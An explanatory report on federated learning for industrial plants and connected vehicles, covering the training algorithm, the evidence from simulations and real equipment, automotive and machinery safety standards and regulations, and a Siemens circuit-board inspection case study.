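# Federated learning in industrial plants and connected vehicles: uses, constraints and safety

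## How federated learning works and where it is proposed

Federated learning is a method of training one machine-learning model on data that stay in many separate places. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, to a coordinating server. The server combines the parameters from all the clients into a global model and returns it to them. A client can be a factory, a company's data centre, a small computer beside a machine, or a car.

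Google introduced the method in 2016. Its best-known use is next-word prediction on Google's phone keyboard, Gboard. The survey *Federated Learning* (2026) describes how millions of Android phones train the keyboard's language model together while the typed text stays on the phones. In industry, a pump maker would like its fault detector to learn from every customer's pumps, and a carmaker would like all its cars to learn from an unusual junction that one of them has encountered. But the raw data may be confidential, legally required to stay in one place or too large to send. In a plant or vehicle, unlike on a keyboard, a wrong output can stop a production line or injure someone.

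### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. *Federated Learning Systems in the Industrial Internet of Things* (Blumauer-Hießl, 2025), a dissertation that Siemens largely funded, describes one round of the standard algorithm, federated averaging (FedAvg), as follows.

1. The server selects some or all of the clients and sends them the current global model.
2. Each selected client splits its data into small batches. For each batch it works out how the model's error changes with each parameter, then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the error. It goes through its data a set number of times.
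3. The client sends the changed parameters to the server and keeps the data.
4. The server averages the parameters, with more weight for clients that have more data. The average is the new global model, and the next round starts from it.

The training rounds continue until they reach a fixed number or the model is good enough. In Blumauer-Hießl's account, the server sends the model back to the clients for evaluation because it holds none of their records.

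Write $S_t$ for the set of clients in round $t$, $n_k$ for the number of samples at client $k$, and $w_t^k$ for the parameters that client $k$ returns. The new global parameters are then

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{\sum_{j \in S_t} n_j}\, w_t^k .$$

Suppose two sites train a model with a single parameter. Site A has 8,000 samples and returns a value of 0.5, while site B has 2,000 samples and returns 1.0. Weighted by sample count, the global value is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.6. Equal weights would give 0.75. Weighting by sample count makes sense if the aim is a low average error over all samples, but less so if B's few samples come from the only machine that has ever failed, because B's result gets only a fifth of the weight.

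Averaging parameters is exact when every client takes a single step using all its data. Client $k$ starts from the shared parameters $w$ and returns $w - \alpha \nabla F_k(w)$, where $F_k$ is its average error and $\alpha$ is the step size. The average, weighted by each client's number of samples $n_k$, is $w - \alpha \sum_k (n_k/n) \nabla F_k(w)$, where $n$ is the total number of samples. This is the step that one computer holding all the data would take. Communicating after every step would need an enormous number of rounds, so FedAvg lets each client take many steps before the server averages. During those steps, each client's model drifts towards the one that best suits its own data.

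### Types of federation

Engineers distinguish federations first by who takes part. A cross-silo federation has a few organisations or sites, between 2 and 100 in Blumauer-Hießl's definition, each with a large dataset and an almost permanent connection. A cross-device federation can have up to ten billion phones or sensors. Only a fraction of them are online at any time, and about 5% of those in a training round drop out because of battery or network problems or because the device is being used for something else.

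Factories fit the cross-silo pattern, while cars could fit either the cross-silo or the cross-device pattern. Vela Romo, Tripp-Barba and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning Frameworks for Intelligent Transportation Systems*, examined 15 federated designs for road transport and classed seven as cross-device and four as cross-silo. They favour the cross-silo approach, with a city or a fleet operator as the client. That is easier to run, but the operator first has to gather data from its vehicles.

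Federated learning can be horizontal or vertical, depending on how the clients' data relate to each other. In horizontal federated learning, every client records the same kinds of measurement on different items, such as vibration along three axes on different pumps. In vertical federated learning, the clients hold different measurements of the same items. For example, an engine supplier has the engine's test data and the vehicle maker has the inspection data for the finished vehicle. The two parties train connected models and have to cooperate again for every prediction, so the link between them becomes part of the running system.

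In synchronous federated learning, the server waits for the selected clients' updates before averaging them, so the slowest client determines how long each round takes. An asynchronous server incorporates each update as it arrives. This suits cars that lose their connection, but some updates will then be based on an out-of-date model. Only one of the 15 transport designs is asynchronous.

In layered designs, roadside units can average the updates from nearby cars before a central computer combines the results. In designs with no server, cars can exchange parameters directly with their neighbours. One layered design that Vela Romo and colleagues describe has cars send raw data to small local data centres for training, so federated learning does not always keep data in the car.

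All these arrangements work best when the clients' data are similar. Data are independent and identically distributed, or IID, when every sample comes from the same distribution and no sample depends on another. Industrial data are usually non-IID, meaning here that the distribution differs from client to client. Blumauer-Hießl gives the example of pumps that move different liquids, where both the vibration readings and the faults differ between sites. A global model can then perform well on average but badly at a particular plant. One remedy is to average only among clients with similar data. Another is personalised federated learning, in which each client keeps some of its own parameters.

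### The alternatives, and the reasons for avoiding them

The two simpler alternatives to federated learning are centralised training, in which the participants pool their data in one place, and local training, in which each participant uses only its own data. A site can compare the federated model with a local one to learn whether joining is worthwhile. Comparison with a centralised model shows what the participants lose by keeping their data apart. A federated model that nearly matches centralised training may still offer no benefit to a plant whose own data were sufficient.

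In *A Survey of Federated Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Chellapandi, Yuan and colleagues (2023) rated centralised training best for cars on unusual or varied data, federated training second and local training last. These ratings are judgements, not measurements, but the order is what one would expect. Quan, Pathirana and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about federated training in *Federated Learning for Cyber Physical Systems*, a survey of systems that join computing to physical equipment. They suggest that it can outperform training on a centralised dataset because the model meets a wider variety of data. That holds only if the centralised dataset leaves some clients out. Pooling the same clients' data would give the same variety, without the models drifting apart between rounds of averaging. The case for federated training therefore depends on what prevents the participants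 from pooling their data.

Trade secrets are the usual obstacle to sharing data in manufacturing. *Application of Federated Machine Learning in Manufacturing* (Hegiste and Legler, 2022) names intellectual property and legal restrictions as reasons why production data are hard to obtain. Blumauer-Hießl interviewed 13 people from 11 Austrian companies and heard of similar problems. A logistics specialist found customer data hard to get, and an interviewee in the metal industry said that subcontractors reveal less the more complex their product is. But the logistics specialist was also afraid of sharing a trained model with direct competitors, which a federation of competitors would require. A product manager in logistics said that customers do share raw data if a contract protects them and they can see the benefit, so a good contract might be cheaper than federated learning for that company.

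Laws can also restrict data sharing. Privacy rules such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation limit what a company may do with personal data, including film of people in the street. Export controls in many countries cover technical data as well as goods, so a maker of controlled parts may not be free to send its process records to a sister plant abroad. Keeping the records at home does not settle whether the same rules apply to parameters trained on them. It also does not guarantee that the records stay private, since model updates can leak information about the data behind them.

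The last common motive for federated learning is to reduce data transmission, though surveys often assume this saving too readily. A model is usually smaller than the dataset, but each client receives and sends it in every round, and Quan and colleagues concede that the total can exceed a single upload of the data. For example, a model with 25 million parameters at four bytes each is 100 megabytes, so over 200 rounds each client receives and sends 40 gigabytes in total. A factory with 10,000 inspection images of one megabyte each could upload them all once with 10 gigabytes.

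The balance looks different for cars, though it is hard to say by how much. The short survey by Chellapandi and colleagues puts a connected car's output at up to one or two terabytes a day. The longer version, *Federated Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Chellapandi, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), gives 20 to 40 terabytes. Even one terabyte is 25 times the traffic in the example above. But a carmaker that trains centrally can upload only the scenes it wants, so the size of that selection should be compared with the traffic from the federated training rounds.

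### Training a model and running it

A federation may need anything from minutes to weeks to train a model, while the finished model may have only milliseconds to produce an output. The two tasks run on separate hardware and fail in different ways. If a factory loses its connection to the server during training, it misses a round, and the next version of the model is a little worse or a little later. If a controller produces its output too late, the machine acts on an old command or on none. One of Blumauer-Hießl's interviewees, a data scientist in the metal industry, described control systems with a cycle of 100 milliseconds, "no more and no less". A round of training would not fit in such a cycle, but the plant can train in the background and install the result later.

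Running a model close to the sensor reduces latency, whether the model was trained by federated learning or in a central data centre. The literature tends to blur this distinction between where a model runs and how it was trained. For example, Vela Romo and colleagues summarise an earlier survey that lists reduced latency among the advantages of federated learning over centralised methods. But a federation whose clients send each new image to a distant server for an answer gains no speed. A claim about response time needs measurements of the model running on its intended hardware, however it was trained.

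Neither kind of success shows that the new model is safe to install. Averaging produces a combination of parameters that no client has trained or tested, and a model that always meets its deadline can still give wrong answers.

### Proposals by the harm an error can do

Most proposals for factories are for lower-risk uses. *Requirements for Using Federated Learning in Manufacturing Supply Chains* (Kallisch and Gómez, 2026) reviewed 21 papers and found five promising areas: predictive maintenance, quality control, production optimisation, collaborative planning and energy management. In maintenance, the output is typically advice, such as a warning that a bearing may soon fail, and a technician decides whether to inspect it.

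A federated model can still give poor advice. Kallisch and Gómez report accuracy close to that of centralised training, but accuracy means little where failures are rare. In *A Federated Learning Framework for Data-Sovereign Predictive Maintenance in Distributed Smart Manufacturing*, Ahmmed (2026) divided a public dataset among simulated factories and reached an accuracy of 97.17%. Precision was 0.60 and recall 0.50, so four in ten alarms were false and the model missed half the failures. These figures imply that about 3.4% of the samples were failures, so a program that never raised an alarm would have been about 96.6% accurate.

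In visual inspection, a false alarm scraps a good part, while a miss lets a defective one through. A missed scratch on a cover is a nuisance, but a missed crack in a brake component can be dangerous. The consequences of errors also vary in intrusion detection, where a model monitors network traffic for signs of an attack. In cars, this traffic runs between the electronic control units inside the vehicle and over radio links to other vehicles and the roadside. A false alarm wastes time if the detector only alerts an analyst, but if the detector can block messages by itself, a false alarm may suppress a legitimate command to a machine or a brake.

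Perception errors can lead more directly to physical harm. The 2023 vehicle surveys list federated models for detecting objects with cameras and laser scanners, recognising traffic signs, labelling the parts of a street scene, and monitoring the driver for distraction or fatigue. A driver-monitoring model that errs gives a needless warning or fails to give a useful one. If an object detector misses a pedestrian, the rest of the driving software may have nothing to react to.

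The short survey by Chellapandi and colleagues includes examples of federated learning for vehicle control, with models that predict the steering angle from a camera image, follow a target speed, or learn by trial and error to avoid collisions. If a model's output goes straight to the steering or the brakes, each error also changes what the car meets next, so small errors can build up.

When machines cooperate, one machine's error can also mislead another. Researchers propose federated learning for robots that learn from each other's work and for vehicles that together detect and locate hazards. Quan and colleagues give a lower-stakes example, in which cars help build a re-routing map for congested roads. Joint training is separate from joint action, since cars that have trained a model together may then drive without exchanging messages, and cars that share what they see while driving may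 be using models from a central data centre.

The same model can move up or down this scale depending on its use. An object detector may have identical parameters whether it sounds a chime or triggers emergency braking, but it needs far stronger evidence for braking. Federated and centralised training both produce a shared model that puts the same mistakes into every client that installs it. Local training largely avoids this problem.

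### How much has run on real equipment

Available counts suggest that very little federated learning research has been tested outside simulation. *A Systematic Literature Review on Federated Machine Learning* (2020), which covered the whole field in its early years, found that 85% of studies relied on simulation alone, 7% on case studies alone and 1% on both, while 7% had no evaluation. Of the 17 papers with only case studies, 11 concerned applications on mobile devices. *Federated Learning for Energy Constrained IoT devices* (2023) reviewed methods for small battery-powered devices. In 52 of its 57 papers, the clients were programs on a large computer, and the other five used real hardware such as phones or Raspberry Pi boards.

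The evidence for road transport in 2026 is similar. Of the 15 designs that Vela Romo and colleagues examined, eight were tested as models alone, five were tested with a simulated network or system, and two had no numerical results. Their tally includes no trials with vehicles in traffic. No study compared federated architectures under controlled conditions, so claims that layered designs suit vehicles better are based on reasoning about delays and connections.

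Blumauer-Hießl writes that industry rarely uses federated learning outside research and proofs of concept. This is an observation rather than a count, but it is the best evidence for factories. It comes from a dissertation that had Siemens funding and aimed to get the method into use, so it is unlikely to reflect hostility to the method.

Researchers have good reasons to simulate federated learning. *Enabling Federated Object Detection for Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) cites safety, regulation and cost as obstacles to tests in real cars. A simulation also lets researchers repeat a run with 10 clients or 1,000 and change one thing at a time. However, *Benchmarking Federated Learning in Edge Computing Environments* (2026) notes that simulations usually assume stable connections and ideal hardware, and warns that the results may overstate how fast a model trains or understate how much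 energy and communication it needs.

The choice of data can inflate a method's results just as much. Shahsavari, Nourmohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, audited more than 60 publications on federated intrusion detection in vehicles. They repeatedly found artificial IID splits, which give every simulated car the same mixture of data and so remove the main difficulty. They also found trivial benchmarks, weak tests against attackers and neglect of the real-time limits of the CAN bus, the network that links a car's control units. Simulated factories made by dividing one dataset, as in Ahmmed's study, have a related problem because they start with the same sensors, data format and definition of a failure. Real companies would have to agree on all of these before the first round of training.

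## What safety standards and regulations require of retrained models

Suppose a carmaker uses federated learning to retrain the camera-based pedestrian detector in 100,000 cars on the road, and the detector can trigger emergency braking. HABES's *A Federated Perception Architecture for Robust Safety-Relevant Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a similar simulation, in which ten cars jointly adapted their object detectors, and reports steadier detection across the cars but gives no figures. In a real fleet, the averaged weights would only be a candidate for release.

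Both standards and laws are relevant to that candidate. International standards are voluntary, but manufacturers rely on them to show that they worked carefully. United Nations vehicle regulations are binding in the countries that apply them, including the EU's member states, the United Kingdom and Japan. In these countries, an authority approves each type of vehicle before it goes on sale. The United States does not apply the regulations, and manufacturers there certify their own cars.

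### What the detector has to achieve

The carmaker starts with ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, whose second edition dates from 2018. The standard adapts IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic control and protection systems. Engineers list the hazards, such as braking for no reason on a motorway. They rate each by how badly it could injure someone, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could prevent the harm. The rating, from A to D, determines how rigorous the development has to be.

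ISO 26262 also requires an analysis of what each change affects. With ordinary software, engineers can often confine a change to a few modules and retest only those. Averaging changes nearly every parameter of a neural network, and almost any parameter can affect the output for any image, so the whole detector needs retesting. The standard's usual measures of how much code the tests have run are also uninformative, because retraining changes only the parameters and not the code.

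A detector can also miss a wheelchair user at dusk when its hardware and code are working as designed. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards like this that arise without a fault. The carmaker has to look for conditions that trigger them, set a criterion for the remaining risk, test against it and keep monitoring after release. Federated learning could help, because a large fleet encounters scenes that a few test cars never would. But a model that improves on wheelchair users may get worse on children, so the carmaker has to retest each candidate on all the known difficult scenes.

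The most specific guidance on machine learning is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800. It is a Publicly Available Specification, which needs less agreement among ISO's members than a full international standard. ISO dropped a proposal for a second part, on general requirements, in March 2026.

In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, Hawkins (2025) works through the specification for a road-sign detector. Hawkins starts from the number of stop signs that a car may miss per 1,000 miles and derives a requirement that the detector find a stop sign in 95% of the camera frames in which one lies within 80 metres. The detector must also place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position and avoid confident detections of signs that do not exist. For testing, Hawkins turns these requirements into a minimum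 mean average precision of 0.90. This score combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are right and how well it locates them.

A pedestrian detector would need its own carefully chosen figures. Across many signs, a detector could meet the 95% figure and still miss one sign in twenty in every frame where that sign appears. For braking, the carmaker should therefore count missed pedestrians as well as missed frames.

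### Training data that the server cannot inspect

ISO/PAS 8800 requires the developer to define what the data must contain, trace those requirements to the safety requirements, and check the dataset against them. A federation can do the first two, but checking the dataset is difficult because the images stay in the cars.

Much of this work normally involves looking at images, as in Hawkins's example. The dataset had about 52,000 images from German roads. The developers removed signs that do not occur in Britain, merged rare classes, thinned out the speed limit signs, trained the people who drew boxes around the signs, and checked a random sample of the boxes. They also found too few images with heavy rain and added synthetic ones.

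Cars could do some of these checks locally. A car can use its camera model and location to exclude data from the wrong camera or country. It can also count its images by type of scene and send the counts to the server, which would reveal gaps without revealing the images. These gaps are likely to be large, because Hawkins requires samples for every viable combination of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage to the sign. The listed levels give 1,728 combinations, or more than 74,000 across 43 classes of sign. This exceeds the number of images, although some combinations cannot occur.

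Labels are harder to check because no person in the car marks the pedestrians in each image. If the old detector supplies the labels, it will label a pedestrian it has missed as empty road, and the new model will learn the same mistake. Comparing the camera with radar or with the driver's braking would catch some of these errors. But a car with a misaligned camera could still pass its own checks, and a hacked car could falsely report that it had passed. Secure aggregation makes such cars harder to detect because it also hides each car's update from the server.

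A car may also overwrite its recordings after training, which would leave investigators no training data to examine if the model later causes an accident. The carmaker can keep the weights from each round, the list of participating cars and the summary counts. These records would show how the model was trained, but not the data it learned from.

Developers already use weights trained on data they have not examined. Hawkins's example starts from a network previously used in an autonomous truck, a choice justified by the similarity of the driving scenes. The developers then train that network on data they have checked, whereas in a federation the unchecked data come last and directly shape the released model.

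A central test set is the best solution to this problem. The carmaker collects and labels its own images, keeps them out of training and tests every candidate model on them, all without needing to see the training data. Hawkins requires the people who create this set to be independent of the developers, and adds hard combinations such as fog with partly hidden signs in low light. In the example, the selected model kept its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5 on the test's scale.

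Such a test supports claims about the situations it contains. If the detector finds all of 3,000 pedestrians, chosen independently from the conditions in which the cars will drive, the carmaker can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in 1,000. But the server has no exact record of what the cars encounter, so the carmaker cannot be sure that the 3,000 are typical. The counts from the cars would help here too. The test set also becomes less useful if the carmaker keeps choosing the round that scores best on it, because part of that round's lead will be luck. The carmaker should therefore use one set to choose the candidate and a fresh one for the final test.

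All this testing has to apply to a fixed model. Carmakers therefore usually test a frozen release, which is one version of the weights that they stop changing and digitally sign. Training can continue on other copies. Personalised federated learning undermines this arrangement because each car keeps some parameters of its own. A fleet of 100,000 cars could have 100,000 different detectors, and a test of one would not cover the others.

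### The failure-rate calculation

The central test measures misses per pedestrian. A failure rate per hour of driving is much harder to establish. If failures occur at a constant rate $\lambda$, the chance of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in $10^8$ hours, that chance must be at most 5% when $\lambda = 10^{-8}$, which gives

$$T = \frac{\ln 20}{10^{-8}} \approx 3 \times 10^{8} \text{ hours}.$$

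If each of the 100,000 cars drives for an hour a day, the fleet must drive for 3,000 days, or just over eight years, without a failure, and shorter trials support much weaker claims.

| Trial with no failures, at one hour per car per day | Total hours | Failure rate it rules out, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 cars for a week | 7,000 | More than one in about 2,300 hours |
| 100,000 cars for a week | 700,000 | More than one in about 230,000 hours |
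| 100,000 cars for 30 days | 3 million | More than one in about 1 million hours |
| 100,000 cars for 3,000 days | 300 million | More than one in about 100 million hours |

A fleet that released a new model every week would never get past the second row with any one model. Hours driven with the old weights are only indirect evidence about the new ones, and they count only if the new model is demonstrably similar to the old one. The carmaker has to argue for that similarity.

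This calculation shows the scale of the problem but is not a legal test. ISO 26262 sets a target of fewer than one failure in $10^8$ hours at its highest level, and IEC 61508 has similar bands, but those figures apply to random hardware failures, such as a chip wearing out. For design and software mistakes, both standards rely mainly on a disciplined development process.

The nearest equivalent in ISO 26262 is the optional proven-in-use argument, which lets a manufacturer reuse a component based on its record in use. At the highest safety level, the argument requires about 1.2 billion hours without an observable incident, at 70% confidence, which would take the example fleet 33 years. The manufacturer must also show that no later change invalidates the record, which would be difficult after retraining.

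### Approving and installing the new version

UN Regulation 155, on cybersecurity, requires the carmaker to run an approved system for managing cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life, including risks from servers outside the vehicle, and to report to the approval authority at least once a year. In a federation, the server and every client can influence the software installed in all the cars, so the risk assessment has to cover all of them.

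UN Regulation 156 requires carmakers to record what each software update changes, which vehicles will receive it and whether it affects any system that the authority has approved. If it does, the authority may have to extend the approval before the update is released. A new pedestrian detector affects emergency braking, which is covered by UN Regulation 152 and its track tests with a pedestrian dummy. These tests are worth repeating, but they cover only a few standard situations.

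Regulation 156 also requires that a car be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state if an update fails or stops halfway. This requirement does not cover a model that installs correctly but then fails to detect pedestrians. The regulation also does not fit a car that changes its own detector through local training, because the carmaker could no longer tell which version each car was running.

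Further rules would apply if the detector were part of a system that drives the car by itself. The UN's vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for such systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The binding version, Regulation 185, covers cars, buses, lorries and some lighter vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Countries have six months to object to a new UN regulation, so Regulation 185 could not take effect before late December.

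Under Regulation 185, a manufacturer has to show that the system poses no unreasonable risk. In minutes published by GlobalAutoRegs, the co-chair of the group that drafted the regulation explained that it relies more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on fixed tests with pass marks. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This approach can accommodate a federated model, but the manufacturer's safety case has to cover data that nobody inspected.

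The rules on updates are unfinished. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafting group still listed system updates and thresholds as open matters in May 2026, and in October the European Commission proposed requiring an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. Such a plan would matter for any shared model, however the manufacturer trained it. A separate UN group on AI in vehicles plans to submit a reference document in June 2027, also according to GlobalAutoRegs.

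The EU's AI Act adds little for cars. It classes AI in a safety component as high-risk if the product needs outside approval, but most of its requirements do not apply directly to vehicles because they are listed in Section B of the Act's Annex I. Instead, the European Commission has to take those requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. A July 2026 amendment kept this arrangement and also lets member states allow real-world tests of AI in Section B products, under a plan agreed with the authorities.

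### Silent running, staged rollout and rollback

Before letting the new detector brake a car, the carmaker can run it alongside the old one. Both receive the same images, but only the old one can trigger braking. The car records when their outputs differ, which shows how the new version behaves in real traffic at almost no risk.

A disagreement between the two detectors does not show which one was right. To find out, either the images have to leave the car so that someone can look at them, or the car needs another sensor, such as radar, to check against. If both detectors miss the same pedestrian, the car records nothing. Two detectors trained from the same starting weights are likely to miss the same things. Because a silent detector has no effect on what happens next, showing how drivers would react to its braking requires a closed-loop test.

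Silent running in customers' cars may also raise a legal question in the EU. The AI Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendment leaves unclear whether running a detector that cannot control the brakes counts as such a test. If it does, the national frameworks will carry over a limit of six months, extendable by another six. The carmaker could find many disagreements in that time, but could not collect the 3,000 days in the calculation above.

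The next step is a staged rollout, in which the new version acts in a small part of the fleet before the rest receive it. This limits the number of people exposed to a bad model and is good at catching gross errors. If the new detector brakes dangerously once in 1,000 hours, 1,000 cars each driven an hour a day should produce about seven such events in a week. If it does so once in a million hours, the same week will almost certainly produce none. The first cars also need to cover the variety of the fleet, since a trial in a dry, sunny region provides little evidence of how the model performs in snow.

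Rollback means reinstalling the previous version when the new one proves worse. It helps only after someone has noticed the problem. The carmaker has to decide in advance which measurements will trigger a rollback, keep the old version compatible with the rest of the car's software and confirm that the approval still covers that version. In a federation, the carmaker also has to roll back the training process, or the next round will start from the bad weights and the fault may return in the next release.

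### The same detector on a factory truck

Different rules apply if a manufacturer fits the detector to a driverless warehouse truck. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, excludes ordinary motor vehicles but covers machines such as this truck. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The older Machinery Directive remains in force until then.

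Under the Machinery Regulation, a third party must assess safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". They are among six categories that the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists as subject to this requirement. Minutes of the Commission's Machinery Expert Group (2026) confirm that manufacturers cannot avoid it by following standards and certifying the product themselves.

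It is unclear whether a frozen detector counts as self-evolving, because the regulation does not define the term (Intertek, 2025). It could cover only systems that keep learning in use, or also those that stopped learning before release. Intertek favours a reading based on what the system can do, regardless of when it learned, but the company sells testing services and its view has no legal force. The Commission is preparing a guide, but IBF Solutions, a consultancy, describes the published chapters as drafts that may still change. A manufacturer that plans regular federated updates would be unwise to assume that freezing each version takes the detector out of the category.

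Other provisions are clearer. The machine must not change its own settings during a learning phase if that could create a hazard, so local training has to use a copy of the model that cannot control the truck. A lost network connection must not create a hazard either. The machine must be able to identify its safety software at any time and keep a record of uploaded versions for five years. If its behaviour is self-evolving, it must also keep data on safety-related decisions for one year, and someone must be able to correct it at all times. These records would help show which model was running when an accident happened, but not what data the clients had trained it on.

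Under the regulation, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a product after sale is responsible for it as a manufacturer. The term covers only changes that the original manufacturer did not foresee or plan, and that increase the risk enough to require certain new protective measures. Regular updates that the manufacturer planned would therefore usually fall outside the definition. A plant that joined a federation on its own initiative and retrained the detector would find it harder to argue that its change did too.

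The AI Act would originally have applied in full to machinery with high-risk AI. The July 2026 amendment moved machinery to Section B, alongside vehicles, and required the Commission to add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation. These must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the Act's rules on risk management, data quality, human oversight and monitoring after sale. Factories will therefore face the problem of uninspected training data under machinery law. EUROGIP, a French occupational risk body, notes that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

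Under the amended Act, AI used only for purposes such as quality control or performance optimisation is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Many of the maintenance and inspection models proposed for federated learning should therefore fall outside the high-risk class and its requirements.

IEC 61508 sets out the engineering method used for many industrial safety systems. It grades safety functions from level 1 to level 4, with stricter development requirements at each level. Its 2010 software tables advise against using AI for fault correction above level 1. This advice covers only that technique, though people sometimes read it as a ban on all AI. Still, it shows that the standard offers little support for justifying a neural network as a worker's only protection.

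IEC 62443 is a family of standards for industrial security. Engineers group equipment with similar security needs into zones and control the connections between them. Four security levels range from protection against accidental misuse to protection against attackers with extensive resources. A federated client needs a connection to an outside server, so it belongs in a different zone from a safety system, such as one that stops a truck. The plant should also check each new model's signature and test the model before installing it.

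### A conventional monitor around the model

The most practical way to use a retrained model near people may be to avoid depending on it for their safety. A warehouse truck can carry a safety-rated laser scanner that stops it whenever anything enters a fixed area ahead. The scanner does not need to recognise a person, and its behaviour stays the same when the model changes. The model can then detect people and slow the truck early or steer it around them. A bad update would cause needless stops or detours, but the truck should still stop in time.

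That arrangement works only if the monitor has its own sensor and enough authority to stop the truck. The truck must also be slow enough to stop within the area the scanner covers. If the model can switch the scanner off or shrink that area, the model becomes part of the safety function again and needs the corresponding evidence.

Cars are harder to protect in this way. A simple monitor can limit how hard or how long the car brakes, which reduces the harm from a false detection. It cannot detect a pedestrian that the detector missed unless it has another way to do so. Radar can help, but a car at 100 km/h cannot brake for every unexplained echo, so the monitor would have to distinguish people from harmless objects, which is the task that machine learning was needed for.

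### Deadlines for running and for training

A monitor or detector also has to respond in time. At 50 km/h a car travels 1.4 metres in 100 milliseconds, so the pedestrian detector's deadline depends on the car's speed, its braking distance and the range at which the detector can detect people. The detector runs in the car, so it does not need the network to meet that deadline.

Machines that control each other over a network have stricter limits. 3GPP, which writes the standards for mobile networks, has published figures for several uses.

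| Use | Time allowed | Reliability or availability | What it constrains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion control in a machine | A message every 0.5 to 2 milliseconds | 99.999% to 99.99999% | Running system |
| Closed-loop process control | A message every 10 milliseconds or more | 99.9999% to 99.999999% | Running system |
| Closely spaced convoy, highest automation | 10 milliseconds | 99.99% | Running system |
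| Cars coordinating an emergency manoeuvre | 3 milliseconds | 99.999% | Running system |
| Federated training of an uncompressed image model | About 1 second to move 132 megabytes each way | No figure | Training |

The times for running systems cover only communication, so the model's computing time must be added. Even with 99.99% reliability, one message in 10,000 is late or lost. At ten messages a second, that is about one every 17 minutes, and the controller needs a safe response each time.

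The figure for federated training is a target for network designers, and missing it only delays the next model. If that model is meant to correct a known hazard, the carmaker can restrict the function or roll back the release while training continues.

Timing test results are also one of the few kinds of evidence that remain largely valid after retraining. The same network with new weights performs the same calculations, so a detector that met its deadline on a given chip should still meet it. The carmaker needs to repeat the test if the network's structure or number format changes, or if the new model flags many more possible pedestrians for later software to check. Silent running needs its own timing test because two detectors then share a computer that may have been sized for one.

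## Circuit board inspection at two Siemens factories

Siemens uses federated learning to help inspect circuit boards for industrial controllers and motor drives at its factories in Erlangen and Amberg, in southern Germany. The main account of the project is *Federated Learning in Industry* (2023), a white paper by Siemens and Katulu, the Hamburg start-up that supplied the federated learning software. Both companies sell the technology, but the paper is one of the few descriptions of a federated model in everyday factory use.

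### The inspection problem

The production line prints solder paste onto the bare board through a stencil and checks the amount and position of the paste at every contact. Machines then place 50 to 1,500 components on the board, and an oven melts the solder. Finally, automated optical inspection (AOI) looks for misplaced components, open joints and solder bridges (unwanted connections between contacts).

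At Erlangen and Amberg, the AOI let some faulty boards through and made false calls, the industry's term for flagging good boards. At another Siemens factory, in Rastatt, the AOI flagged 40% of boards, and 97.5% of those flags were false calls, according to a Siemens case study. Operators there had to check 400 of every 1,000 boards by hand to find 10 with real faults. Operators who see so many false calls grow tired of them and start to approve faulty boards too.

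Before the federated project, the Erlangen and Amberg team used a model to correct the AOI's mistakes. It applied XGBoost, a program that combines many decision trees, to process data from the whole line. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the measurements. The model worked only for the board variants in its training data, and engineers had to adapt it for each new variant, production line and site.

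XGBoost also does not suit federated averaging. Trees grown at two factories can split the data on different features in a different order, so they have no matching parameters to average. Federated methods for trees exist, but Siemens and Katulu replaced the trees with a neural network, which has the same set of parameters at both sites.

### From the production line to the cloud

The system has four layers, and a new version of the model passes through them as follows.

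1. On the production line, a small industrial computer collects readings from the machines' controllers and prepares them. It also runs the current model on each new board.
2. In the factory, a larger computer stores the readings in a database and trains the local copy of the model. Katulu's software converts the data to a common format, because the lines have equipment of different makes and ages. It also adds noise to the parameters before sending them, a form of differential privacy meant to stop anyone reconstructing the data.
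3. In a public cloud, Katulu's server checks the identity of each factory and combines their parameters into a global model.
4. In a private cloud, an automatic process downloads the global model and tests it on the factory's own data. If the model does well enough, the process packages it for release, and staff can install it on the line's computers with one click.

The test in the private cloud matters most for reliability because neither factory has used the combined model before. If a factory loses its connection to Katulu's server, the line's computer can keep inspecting boards with the current model.

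Erlangen and Amberg could have pooled their data. Both factories gave Katulu their initial datasets, and its engineers developed the first model with direct access to them. Restrictions on sharing data matter more for the planned expansion to factories in China, because Siemens treats its production data as intellectual property that export controls may cover. The first two sites therefore served as a trial of federated learning.

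### The reported results

Siemens and Katulu report that the federated model's F1 score rose from 84% to 98% in operation, and its recall from 77% to 95%. The F1 score combines precision $P$, the share of the model's detections that are right, with recall $R$, the share of real cases that it finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The starting figures imply a precision of about 92%. The later figures are harder to reconcile, because a recall of exactly 95% would give an F1 score of only 97.4% even with perfect precision. They would be consistent if the recall was actually just under 95.5% and the precision at least 99.6%, or if the companies averaged the two scores in different ways.

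The white paper also does not make clear whether the recall refers to faulty boards or false calls. It describes the model as detecting anomalies, so the recall probably refers to faulty boards, in which case the model missed one in 20. If it refers to false calls, one in 20 of those still reached an operator, which is a much smaller problem. The white paper does not say how many boards or faults the scores are based on. It says manual inspection costs fell "significantly" in both factories, but gives no amount.

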